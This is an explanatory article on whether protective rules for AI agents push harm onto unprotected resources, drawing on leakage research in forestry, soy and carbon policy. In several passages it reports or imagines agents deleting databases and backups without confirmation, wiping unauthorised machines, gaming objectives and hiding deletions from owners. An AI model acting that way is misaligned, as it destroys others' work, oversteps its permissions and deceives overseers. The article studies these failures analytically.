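# Do rules that protect some things from AI agents push harm onto others? Leakage in conservation, climate policy and AI side-effect constraints

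## What is leakage, and how could a rule for an AI agent leak?

Leakage is harm that a protective rule pushes onto something it does not cover. The word comes from conservation and climate policy, where researchers use it for farming that moves from a new reserve into the forest next door, or for factory production that moves out of a country with strict carbon rules. Something similar could happen with an AI agent, which is software that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running commands or editing files.

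Suppose a company tells an agent to free space on a shared storage system but forbids it to delete customer records. Those records are the largest files there, and without the rule the agent would have deleted some of them. Instead, it deletes the next largest files, which are another team's backups. The agent has obeyed its instructions and the customers lose nothing, but the other team has no backups left. If the agent would have left the backups alone without the rule, then the rule caused their loss, which is leakage.

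Agents already do damage on this scale. Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, said his agent was doing a routine task when it deleted the company's database and then all the backups without asking for confirmation (Euronews, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, 2026). Afterwards the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Someone investigating that deletion could at least find a broken rule, whereas the agent in the storage example broke none.

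### Side effects and the rules against them

A side effect is a change an agent causes that its task did not call for. Some side effects are harmless. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) call only the undesired ones "negative side effects". They argue that designers cannot foresee all of these because any model of the world an agent uses is incomplete.

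The topic took shape in AI safety research with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. An objective that covers only one aspect of the agent's surroundings gives it no reason to avoid disrupting the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

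That indifference is much of the reason to expect leakage. An agent that doesn't care about the backups has no reason to delete them while there is an easier way to free space. If a rule forbids the easier way, deleting the backups may become the easiest option left. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with harm that the designer fails to prevent because the list of protected things has gaps. Leakage is a stronger claim, that protecting the things on the list increases harm to the things left off it.

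The ban on deleting customer records is a category rule, which protects only the members of a named kind of thing. Customer records are the protected resource, and the backups are an unprotected one. An unprotected resource that serves the actor's purpose nearly as well as the protected one is a substitute. Climate policy also has category rules, such as the European Union's border charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imported goods. In the trade model of *The Network Effects of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025), the charge lowers the emissions embodied in direct imports but pushes buyers towards inputs it does not cover. Emissions in countries without a national carbon market still fall by 0.19% in the model under the full version of the charge, so the substitution reduces the benefit without cancelling it.

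A category rule for an agent is usually a list. A blacklist forbids the targets or actions it names and allows everything else; the storage rule is a blacklist with one entry. A whitelist allows only the targets or actions it names, as in "delete only what is in the temporary folder". Commercial coding agents offer both. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, "deny" rules block a tool, "ask" rules make the agent request confirmation, and "allow" rules let it proceed without manual approval. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Codex users can set either an allowlist or a denylist of websites, and the software by default restricts file edits to the current workspace, which amounts to a whitelist of places.

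However, a user may intend a list as a whitelist, and an agent may treat it as a blacklist. In the system card for *GPT-5.6*, a later model, OpenAI traced much of the misbehaviour it saw in coding work to over-eagerness and to a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumed that actions were allowed unless explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. To an agent that assumes this, anything not listed as off limits is a possible substitute.

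An impact penalty applies to any change the agent makes to the world, not just changes to things on a list. In principle, deleting the backups would therefore incur the same penalty as deleting equally valuable customer records. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact, measured against what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive. They also recognized that passivity is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box is still doing something.

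### The leakage rate

Researchers express the size of a leak as a ratio. For carbon, the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, divides the increase in emissions outside the countries that act by the reduction in emissions inside them. The general form, with $H$ for harm, is

$$L = \frac{H_{\text{outside}}^{\text{with rule}} - H_{\text{outside}}^{\text{without rule}}}{H_{\text{inside}}^{\text{without rule}} - H_{\text{inside}}^{\text{with rule}}}$$

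where "inside" means the things the rule covers. The top line is the harm the rule added elsewhere and the bottom line is the harm it prevented. The net benefit of the rule is therefore the harm prevented multiplied by $(1 - L)$.

In the storage example, suppose we measure damage by the hours of work needed to repair it, and that the rule spares the company 40 hours of rebuilding customer records.

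| Change in harm to the backups | Leakage rate | Net hours saved | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours less | −0.25 | 50 | The benefit spread beyond the rule |
| None | 0 | 40 | The rule removed the harm |
| 20 hours more | 0.5 | 20 | Half of the harm moved |
| 40 hours more | 1 | 0 | All of the harm moved |
| 60 hours more | 1.5 | −20 | The rule made things worse |

If the agent was never going to touch the customer records, the rule prevented nothing, so the denominator of the leakage rate is zero and the rate is undefined.

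A leakage rate can exceed 1. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) identifies provinces where a ban on Bitcoin mining would raise global emissions, because the displaced computers would emit more than a ton elsewhere for every ton avoided locally. Standard definitions nevertheless tend to assume a rate between 0 and 1. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), for example, write in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* that increases elsewhere can "partially" offset reductions.

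A rate below 0 is negative leakage. This could happen if the ban on touching customer records made the storage agent more cautious in general, so that it began to check with the owners of other files before deleting them. A panel of the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, noted that carbon-crediting programmes disagree about which direction counts as positive. The panel proposed calling a fall in emissions outside a project "positive leakage", though the formula above gives a negative number for that fall.

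The numerator and denominator must also use the same unit, and the choice of unit can change the result. Measured in gigabytes, the storage agent's leakage rate is 1 if it deletes as much backup data as it would have deleted customer data. Measured in damage, the rate could be close to 0 if the backups were stale duplicates, or far above 1 if they were the only copy of something important. *Time to fix the biodiversity leak* (Balmford, Ball and colleagues, 2025) gives two hypothetical cases in which the unit matters in the same way. In each, a country takes 1,000 square kilometres of farmland out of production to restore habitat, and farmers elsewhere replace the entire lost crop, so the leakage rate measured in food is 1. Restoring soy land in Brazil probably still reduces expected extinctions overall, since most of the replacement soy comes from less biodiverse countries. Restoring arable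 land in the United Kingdom probably increases them, because the replacement imports come very largely from places with more species to lose. The paper calls these analyses deliberately simplified.

### Two channels

In activity-shifting leakage, the actor under the rule moves the restricted activity somewhere else. The standard example, in the IPCC's *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry* (2000), is a project that stops a forest from being turned into farmland but displaces the farmers, who then clear trees outside the project's boundary.

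The AI counterpart is an agent that meets an obstacle, keeps its goal and searches for another route. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card describes a similar incident. A user had authorised the model to delete three remote virtual machines, identified by name. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might have been lost. The incident shows a current model treating other machines as substitutes for its targets, and activity-shifting leakage requires this kind of substitution. It was not itself leakage, because no protective rule had blocked the original targets.

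Market leakage occurs when a rule cuts supply, prices rise or demand goes unmet, and producers not bound by the rule increase their output to fill the gap. Balmford and colleagues cite the protection of old-growth forest in the American Pacific Northwest, which reduced the annual timber harvest there by about 2.1 billion board-feet and prompted an increase of 1.7 billion elsewhere in North America, not necessarily by the same loggers. The leakage rate for timber was therefore about 0.81, though the rate for damage to wildlife may differ.

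With AI agents, the equivalent happens when a user or a second agent takes over the blocked work. The first agent reports that it cannot free enough space without touching customer records. The disk is still full, so an engineer deletes the backups by hand or gives the job to another agent that has no such rule. No price has to change for this to happen. The arrangement is also realistic, since *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes workplaces where several agents share one system and each holds permissions far wider than its task requires. A test of only the first agent would record no leakage, because that agent did no harm.

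Climate policy can also cause leakage through fuel prices. When countries with climate policies burn less fossil fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more, according to the IPCC's 2007 assessment. Similarly, if AI agents share a quota of computing time or network capacity, restraint by one might leave more for the others to use, and possibly to misuse. This is an inference from the economics, and it depends on the resource being scarce.

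### Loopholes, escaped data and harm that would have happened anyway

In computing, "leakage" more often means the escape of confidential data. OpenAI's list of serious misbehaviour by coding agents includes uploading code, credentials or personal data to unapproved services. Such an upload would be leakage in the environmental sense only if a rule caused it, for instance if a ban on one file-sharing service led the agent to use an unvetted competitor.

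A rule has a loophole when the thing it protects can still be harmed in a way the rule doesn't forbid. For example, an agent that may not delete customer records could overwrite them with blanks. A leak moves the harm to something else. Kanchi built an experimental example of a loophole with two agents on a simulated security team. Each was responsible for one incident, and both needed the same escalation slot, which went to the incident with the higher severity rating. An agent could hold its colleague back by tampering with the colleague's incident or by exaggerating the severity of its own. Two different safeguards each blocked all the tampering, and the colleague's avoidable missed deadlines fell from 14 or 15 in 40 runs to at most one in 40. Neither safeguard could detect exaggeration, which counts as a loophole because it harms the colleague the safeguards were meant to protect. Even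 so, the fall in missed deadlines suggests that most of the harm disappeared in this set-up. Closing a loophole means forbidding more ways of harming the same thing, whereas stopping a leak means protecting more things or making the agent less inclined to look for a substitute.

Of these, harm that unprotected things would have suffered even without the rule is the hardest to tell apart from leakage, because the two look the same when they happen. If the storage agent had planned from the start to delete both the customer records and the backups, the rule saved the records and had no effect on the backups. InforMEA's *Leakage*, a glossary entry for the Kyoto Protocol's project schemes, accordingly restricts the term to changes that are "measurable and attributable" to the project. Accident reports seldom allow that attribution. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues,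 2026) collects 695 documented failures of deployed AI agents. In one, an Amazon coding agent set out to fix a bug and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Many of the people who lost service had never dealt with the agent. Their loss was clearly a side effect, but an account of what one agent did cannot show what it would have done under different rules.

The IPCC described leakage from forest projects in 2000, but the usual reference for nature reserves is Ewers and Rodrigues (2008), *Estimates of reserve effectiveness are confounded by leakage*. They drew on a study of the Peruvian Amazon by Oliveira and colleagues. According to Mongabay's *Do parks worsen deforestation through leakage* (2008), that study found that deforestation fell inside a newly restricted area and rose outside the surrounding forest concessions. Ewers and Rodrigues warned that leakage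 makes a reserve look more effective than it is. For example, if two equal blocks of forest would each lose 100 hectares a year, a reserve on one might cut its loss to 60 hectares and push the other 40 hectares of clearing onto the other block, where the loss would rise to 140. Anyone comparing the two blocks would credit the reserve with a difference of 80 hectares, although the total loss would still be 200.

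As a remedy, Ewers and Rodrigues proposed comparing both areas with a baseline level of human impact, though they conceded that establishing one is not straightforward. The comparison needs a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. AI developers can estimate this more easily than conservationists can, because they can run the same agent on a copy of the same storage system with the rule switched off. However, agents vary from one run to the next, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

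## When does a rule move harm, and when does it remove it?

A rule that stops an agent from using something removes the harm if the agent does without it, and moves the harm if the agent uses something else instead. The harm may grow or shrink when it moves. Most rules remove some harm and move some, and an example with made-up numbers shows what determines how much of each.

### Three archives and a ban

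Suppose an agent can draw on three resources, A, B and C, such as three teams' archives that it clears to free space. Taking $x$ units from any one of them takes $x^2/2$ in effort, so the next unit from that resource takes $x$, a little more than the last. Extra space also becomes less valuable as the agent frees more of it. Once the agent has taken $Q$ units in total, one more is worth $60 - Q/3$. The agent weighs only its own effort against its own benefit and ignores damage to the archives.

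It keeps taking until the next unit costs as much as it is worth. Without any rule it takes the same amount from each archive, so $Q = 3x$ and

$$x = 60 - \frac{3x}{3}, \quad \text{which gives } x = 30.$$

That is 90 units altogether. Now a rule forbids it to touch A. With two archives left, $Q = 2x$ and

$$x = 60 - \frac{2x}{3}, \quad \text{which gives } x = 36.$$

The rule spares 30 units at A, but the agent takes 6 more from B and 6 more from C. The leakage rate is therefore 12/30, or 40%. The agent gives up the other 18 units because they are no longer worth the effort.

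That rate is measured in units, but losing a unit may do more harm in one archive than in another. If C holds the only copies of things and each unit lost there does three times the harm, the rate weighted by harm is 80%. At five times the harm it is 120%, and the rule causes more harm than it prevents. If the agent must have 90 units and cannot accept fewer, it will take 45 from B and 45 from C, so every unit spared at A is lost from one of the other two.

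| Situation | Harm prevented at A | Harm added at B and C | Leakage rate | Total harm before and after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally fragile | 30 | 12 | 40% | 90 → 72 |
| C three times as fragile | 30 | 24 | 80% | 150 → 144 |
| C five times as fragile | 30 | 36 | 120% | 210 → 216 |
| A five times as fragile | 150 | 12 | 8% | 210 → 72 |
| Equally fragile, but the agent must have 90 units | 30 | 30 | 100% | 90 → 90 |

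The agent behaves identically in the first four rows, and only the damage per unit differs. Someone who watched the agent without knowing what the archives held could not tell a rule that leaks 8% from one that leaks 120%.

A longer blacklist does not always help either. If the rule forbids B as well as A, the agent takes 45 units from C, 15 more than it would have taken with no rule. If the archives are equally fragile, the leakage rate falls to 25%, because the rule now spares 60 units. But if C is five times as fragile, total harm comes to 225, compared with 216 when only A is protected and 210 with no rule. Protecting B increases the harm because it pushes the agent onto the most fragile archive. A whitelist that allowed only A and B would have kept the agent away from C.

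### The general formula

Economists worked out the same relationship for forests. Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004), in *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, consider a programme that pays some landowners to stop harvesting. Market leakage follows as the owners of other forests cut more. The leakage rate for carbon is

$$L = \frac{e\,\gamma\,C_N}{\left[\,e - E\,(1 + \gamma\varphi)\,\right] C_R}$$

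where:

- $e$ is the price elasticity of supply, the percentage by which owners increase their harvest when the price rises by 1%;
- $E$ is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers change their purchases when the price rises by 1%. It is normally negative, and it is zero if they will pay anything for the same amount;
- $\gamma$ measures how well other timber replaces the reserved timber, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly);
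- $\varphi$ is the harvest that the programme stops, divided by the harvest from all the other forests beforehand;
- $C_N$ is the carbon lost per unit of harvest in the other forests, and $C_R$ is the carbon saved per unit of harvest forgone in the reserve.

Suppose the timber is interchangeable and the carbon per unit is the same everywhere. Let $Q_N$ be the original harvest from the other forests. The reserve used to supply a further $\varphi Q_N$, so at the old price buyers still want $(1+\varphi)Q_N$. If the price rises by a fraction $p$, supply from the other forests grows to $Q_N(1+ep)$ and demand shrinks to $(1+\varphi)Q_N(1+Ep)$. These are equal when $p = \varphi/[e - E(1+\varphi)]$. The extra harvest is $epQ_N$, so its ratio to the harvest forgone, $\varphi Q_N$, is $e/[e - E(1+\varphi)]$.

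In the archive example, $e = 1$, $E = -1$ and $\varphi = 30/60 = 0.5$, so the formula gives $1/2.5$, or 40%, as before. The value the agent places on one more unit, which rises from 30 to 36, serves as the price because there is no market. With $E = 0$, the formula gives 100%, the same result as for the agent that must have its 90 units.

A rule mostly removes harm when the actor has no good substitute, can scale back its goal, or has substitutes that are harder to damage than what the rule protects. Otherwise, it mostly moves harm elsewhere. The formula also includes how easily the actor can take more from what remains. If B and C were already nearly exhausted, the agent could hardly turn to them, however useful they were.

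Substitutes are easy to misjudge. Murray and colleagues give the example of a ban on cutting mahogany at one site in Bolivia. Mahogany has few close replacements, so buyers will keep looking for it even as the price climbs. The ban could therefore push logging to other sites in Bolivia and Brazil, which are good substitutes for the protected site even though other woods are poor substitutes for mahogany.

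Small projects leak less in absolute terms, but because $\varphi$ is in the denominator, they leak more in proportion to what they save. Murray and colleagues wrote partly to show that leakage matters even for a reserve in a country too small to move the world price of timber. They accept that logging elsewhere in that country will barely change, but the replacement timber comes from abroad, so an assessor who counts only domestic logging will miss it. A blacklist with one entry is the equivalent of the small reserve for AI agents.

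Software agents may be prone to leakage. A logger who wants more timber has to move to steeper or more remote ground, whereas an agent that deletes files by command can delete the thousandth file about as easily as the first, which corresponds to a high $e$. With $e = 10$ and the other values as before, the leakage rate by quantity rises from 40% to 87%. Many of the tasks people give to agents are also all or nothing, such as making a test pass or freeing enough space for an installation, which corresponds to an $E$ near zero. Both features push the rate towards 100% wherever a good substitute is available. This is an inference from the formula, and it assumes that the agent keeps pursuing its goal. An agent that stops and tells the user it cannot finish has abandoned the goal, so it causes no leakage itself.

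### What the formula gives for real forests

Murray and colleagues checked the formula against the logging restrictions in the Pacific Northwest. Wear and Murray's statistical model of the lumber market estimates that private landowners in the West replaced 43% of the lost federal harvest. Including the American South raises the figure to 58%, and including Canada as well raises it to 84% (the earlier figure of about 0.81 comes from rounded harvests). The formula predicted 87%. This match is weaker evidence than it seems because the elasticities came from the same statistical model, but it does suggest that the simple version loses little accuracy.

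For carbon, Murray and colleagues used a larger simulation of American farming and forestry, and found leakage rates from below 10% to above 90%. Rates differed widely even among programmes that stop landowners turning forest into farmland. When such a programme also banned logging, the rate was 8.9% on the eastern side of the Pacific Northwest and 92.2% in the Lake States. Allowing logging lowered the rate in every region. In the Corn Belt, a version that allowed logging had a rate of −4.4%, perhaps because higher timber prices led owners elsewhere to invest in their forests. They warn against reading much into that single small figure.

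Relative fragility explains part of the variation in leakage. When old-growth forest on the western side of the Pacific Northwest was set aside, leakage was only 16% because the logging moved to younger forests that hold less carbon. Leakage was 68% for forest set aside in the South-Central states, partly because some of the logging moved into the carbon-rich Northwest.

Newer work also finds that the amount of activity displaced does not reliably indicate how much harm is displaced. *Global forest carbon leakage and substitution effect potentials* (Schulte, Lauri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that leakage for the Swedish forest sector is 40 to 60% of the timber harvest but 50 to 80% of the forest carbon. Carbon leakage can also be lower than harvest leakage. *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry* (2025) uses a global timber model and finds that harvest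 leakage is a poor proxy for carbon leakage, and that some project designs have negative carbon leakage.

The effect of scale also differs in that model. According to *Forest Carbon Projects May Help More Than We Thought*, a summary by The Nature Conservancy, which co-led the research, a new project leaks more if many similar projects already surround it. In the archive example, protecting B after A leaks less than protecting A did. The global model accounts for forest regrowth and changes in how owners manage their forests, which the formula leaves out, so the effect of scale may depend on whether the unprotected resource can recover. Deleted backups do not grow back, so the simpler formula is a closer match for the storage agent.

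### Agents that use up whatever their objective omits

The agent in the archive example stops at 30 units because its effort rises. AI safety researchers have often worried about an agent that doesn't stop. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a robot an incomplete description of what they want.

In their model, the state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ attributes, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Having more of one attribute therefore eventually means having less of another. Each attribute $i$ cannot fall below a floor $b_i$. The person can describe only $J < L$ of the attributes to the robot, which maximises a proxy utility that depends on those alone.

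According to Theorem 1, if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its minimum in that state. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one of these attributes is still above its minimum in the final state. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on raising an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy utility, so the robot had not reached its optimum.

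The paper's example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimises the proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with any other pair of attributes.

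The best possible state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. If zero is the floor for each attribute and the proxy is a simple sum, a system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with those two at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the omitted attributes lose out, but it doesn't follow that protecting one attribute makes things worse for the rest. Suppose the designers add diversity to the proxy. The system now ends with three attributes at about 5.8 and a total of 17.3. Well-being is at zero, but it was already at zero before diversity was protected, so the leakage rate is 0. Protecting archive A causes leakage only because the agent had left something in B and C. If an agent already takes everything it can reach, it does enormous harm, but protecting one thing can't shift more harm onto the others. An incomplete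 objective is therefore a separate problem from a leaky rule, even though both harm things the designers left out.

Driving some attributes to their floors need not leave people worse off overall, but Theorem 2 gives a condition under which it does. For every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and are at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then either breaks the resource limit or takes utility below that level. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually brings the person down to that level or below, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

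The proviso about floors matters. If the recommendation system had started with all four attributes at 3, for a total of 12, ending at 14.1 would have been an improvement, despite the harm to well-being. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues on these grounds that compactness is too weak to show that optimising a proxy does damage. He also argues that it is too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. By Theorem 1, full optimisation must then leave people worse off than they started. This condition is easier to check in a particular case. For example, a company can ask whether losing every backup would be worse than having no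 agent at all, and the answer is usually obvious.

Giving an agent an objective that mentions everything people care about isn't enough if the agent trades those things off at different rates than people do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that, if the possible states are bounded, such an agent can end up at the worst point on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. In the paper's example, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong exchange rate between the two, it buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as it can and sacrifices satisfaction entirely.

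A protective rule whose list has no gaps can therefore still concentrate harm in one place. For example, a charge on all three archives that was too low for C could steer the agent towards it. However, Cross and colleagues prove only that such an agent can exist. They don't address how likely training is to produce one. They also point out that such an agent at least wastes nothing, since it always ends up on the frontier.

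### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes what an agent may do when somebody blocks its preferred option, which none of these theorems covers. If an agent thinks $X$ is the best way to reach its goal and its designers penalise $X$, its next best option may be the one most like $X$ that avoids the penalty.

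The entry illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to think of giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, and it starts planning research into a new one. After they forbid it to administer any drug by force, it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying people to do it, then running an advertising campaign for heroin. Each fix works until the AI becomes capable enough to see another option.

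According to Arbital, three conditions make this pattern likely. The agent must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that it moves to the next option when one is blocked. There must be too many options for anyone to list all those similar to the forbidden one. And the designers must be unable to write down exactly what they value, since otherwise they would have made that the agent's goal. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. A designer who forbids the centre square can check the whole board and confirm that no other square is strategically equivalent, so the ban is complete. The same should be true of an agent with only a few possible actions.

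Most agents have far more options than that. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases of AI systems exploiting whatever they found in their surroundings, including blind spots in a learned model of the world and bugs in a physics simulator that let agents "surf" on boxes. These cases support the claim about rich settings, though most involve systems gaming a task rather than responding to a new prohibition.

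In the formula's terms, Arbital describes an agent that has excellent substitutes and won't scale back its goal. But much of what happens in the happiness story is the agent finding a loophole rather than leakage, because cocaine harms the same people heroin would have. The argument predicts leakage only if the nearest unblocked option damages something else, as when the storage agent moves from customer records to another team's backups. It also doesn't give a leakage rate, because the next best option could be harmless, almost as harmful as the first, or much worse.

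In the discussion below the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the basic point but doubted its relevance. He thought nobody was likely to build a system that maximised some quantity and rely on improvised penalties to rule out bad solutions, because the approach would so obviously fail. The entry's author replied that an advanced agent would probably search for the best option in a complex setting even if it wasn't designed around an explicit goal. Each has been partly right so far. Today's commercial agents don't maximise a written formula, but their users restrain them with improvised prohibitions, including the "deny" rules in coding tools.

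### Learning from the patches

A person told not to delete customer records doesn't assume that deleting the backups is allowed, and an agent might learn to generalise in the same way. Suppose its owners forbid it to delete customer records, then backups after one accident, then audit logs after another. The agent could infer from these rules that it shouldn't delete anything somebody still needs. A rule about one kind of file would then also protect files that nobody had named, so its leakage could be negative.

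Several lessons fit the same patches, however. Our agent might equally conclude that it should not delete files whose owners will notice, and so hide its deletions. Which lesson it learns depends on its training and on which is simplest to represent, and the intended lesson is not always the simplest. A word like "poisonous" seems simple to people, but the set of molecules it describes is extremely complicated. Arbital's entry argues that a list of examples written by humans is unlikely to pin down a concept like "harmful" any better. That argument predates language models, which learn a great deal about such concepts from human writing. But a model that has the concept may not apply it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 reads instructions permissively, which means it treats each prohibition as covering only what it names.

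Some current methods patch the reward rather than the rule. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a method that lowers a learned reward locally, around behaviour that users or automated checkers have identified as unwanted. This reduces the agent's incentive without physically preventing the behaviour, and the paper distinguishes it from a formal safety shield. Leakage would depend on how much behaviour the patch covers. If it lowers the reward for deleting customer records but leaves the reward for free space intact, the agent has as much incentive to delete the backups as before.

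*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that hard constraints, which block an action outright, sometimes remove a known exploit more directly than a penalty on the system's overall drift does. It also notes that what a constraint guarantees depends on the quantity it controls. For example, a block on deleting customer records controls what happens to those records but does not change the agent's need for space.

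Repeated patching works in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, under demanding conditions. The person has to update the proxy at regular intervals so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. The robot must change the world slowly enough that little changes between updates, and it must never destroy an unmentioned attribute for no gain. Neth replies that this requires the person to measure how much every attribute matters, and that people use proxies because they can't measure this.

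The condition about speed relates to the agent's capability, which is also decisive in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026). They observe that most known cases of AI systems gaming their objectives have been benign, and that designers could usually fix them by changing the objective. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a coding agent that changed an electricity grid's software at random would probably not get any change accepted, so it would be unlikely to cause a blackout. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something useful.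 A weak agent that meets a ban may therefore give up because it cannot find a substitute, and the rule will appear to have removed the harm. The same rule could move the harm elsewhere once a more capable model takes over.

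## How much harm has nature protection moved elsewhere?

Estimates of leakage from nature protection range from slightly below zero to about 5, where 5 means five times as much harm elsewhere as the project prevents. Much of the spread comes from what researchers count and how far away they look. Some count timber or crops, while others count forest, carbon or species at risk. Their searches range from a few kilometres beyond the edge of a reserve to trade across oceans.

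### Timber from the Pacific Northwest

In the late 1980s the US government began selling much less timber from its forests in the West, partly to conserve old growth. Wear and Murray (2004), in *Federal timber restrictions, interregional spillovers, and the impact on US softwood markets*, built a statistical model of the softwood market to simulate how the cuts affected prices and trade. They estimated that the cuts raised lumber prices by roughly 15% in the mid-1990s. Lumber producers in the West lost business while those in the South and Canada gained it, and timber producers gained in every region.

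The replacement rates of 43%, 58% and 84% in the previous section come from this model and differ only in the area counted. The policy's estimated net reduction in logging is 57% of the reduction on federal land if only the West is counted, but 16% if the South and Canada are included. Any extra logging overseas would lower that further.

These figures measure timber rather than damage. Balmford and colleagues think the replacement logging probably did substantial harm to wildlife, but they don't quantify it. For carbon, Murray and colleagues estimate a leakage rate of 16% for old growth in the western part of the same region. This suggests that most of the logging can move elsewhere without most of the carbon loss moving with it, though the 16% comes from a different model.

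### Soy in Brazil and wheat in Britain

Balmford and colleagues imagine two restoration projects, one on Brazilian soy land and one on British arable land, that separate displaced activity from displaced damage more clearly. They assume in both cases that the lost crop is fully replaced elsewhere, so the examples estimate how much harm production does if it all moves, but provide no evidence about how much of it moves.

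In the Brazilian case, the replacement soy comes mainly from Argentina, the United States, Paraguay, Uruguay and China. According to the University of Cambridge, where Balmford works, the gain to species in Brazil could be about five times the harm done in those countries. In the British case, the harm abroad is about five times the gain at home. Australian oilseed rape accounts for 40% of that harm. The rest occurs in France, Germany, Italy, Ukraine and Poland.

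Less displacement would reduce the harm in proportion, so the leakage rate for damage is

$$L_{\text{damage}} = d \times r$$

where $d$ is the share of the lost production that others replace, and $r$ is the harm from replacing all of it divided by the harm prevented at home. With $r$ at about 0.2, the Brazilian project remains worthwhile even if $d$ is 1. With $r$ at about 5, the British project breaks even only if $d$ falls to 20%. If others replaced 40% of the lost crops, the project would still do twice as much harm as good.

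The value of $r$ is uncertain. Balmford and colleagues used current yields and assumed that replacement crops would come from the same mix of countries that supplies the market now. If farmers met the extra demand by growing more on existing fields, the damage would be smaller.

### The Amazon soy moratorium

Under the Amazon Soy Moratorium, a voluntary pact launched in 2006, major traders refused to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared after July 2008. The pact was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets farmers in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their land. It was a category rule that covered soy from the Amazon but not cattle, other crops or soy from the rest of Brazil.

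Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, used a model of the world economy in which farmers compete for land and countries trade crops to simulate 2011 to 2016 with and without the moratorium. In their main version, the moratorium stops all conversion of forest to farmland in any municipality where its members buy at least 75% of the exported soy. Farmland becomes scarcer and rents rise, so clearing forest outside those municipalities becomes more profitable.

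In the simulation, the moratorium saved 409,000 hectares of forest where it applied. Extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil cancelled 53% of that, and extra clearing abroad cancelled a little over 3%. The net saving was 180,000 hectares.

Villoria and colleagues attribute the high domestic leakage rate to the pact's narrow coverage, since the covered municipalities held only 10% of Brazil's forest. When they simulated a rule binding every company that exports Brazilian soy to the European Union, coverage rose to 15% of the forest and domestic leakage fell to 43%. The simple formula also predicts that leakage falls as coverage grows.

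The foreign rate is low for a different reason. Some soy production moved abroad, but mostly to the United States, where farmers planted it on land they already farmed. In the model, they converted fewer than 150 extra hectares of American forest, so the move did little damage to forests. Villoria and colleagues warn, however, that American prairies and wetlands may have suffered. They also doubt that the result would hold for palm oil, which grows mostly in climates that support humid tropical forest.

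The model doesn't capture evasion because it assumes that farmers in covered municipalities obey. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* describes how evasion works and reports that only 45% of soy traders wrote the moratorium's terms into contracts with their indirect suppliers, from whom they buy through intermediaries. In 2018, soy still grew on about 882 square kilometres of Amazon land cleared after the cut-off date.

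Cattle rules worked less well in the same forest. After meat-packers began monitoring the ranches that supplied them directly, those ranches cleared less forest. But other ranchers moved their cattle through compliant ranches before sale, and the meat-packers' commitments had little effect on overall deforestation. Part of this is cheating, but it is also leakage to the extent that the rule led unmonitored ranches to clear more than they would have otherwise.

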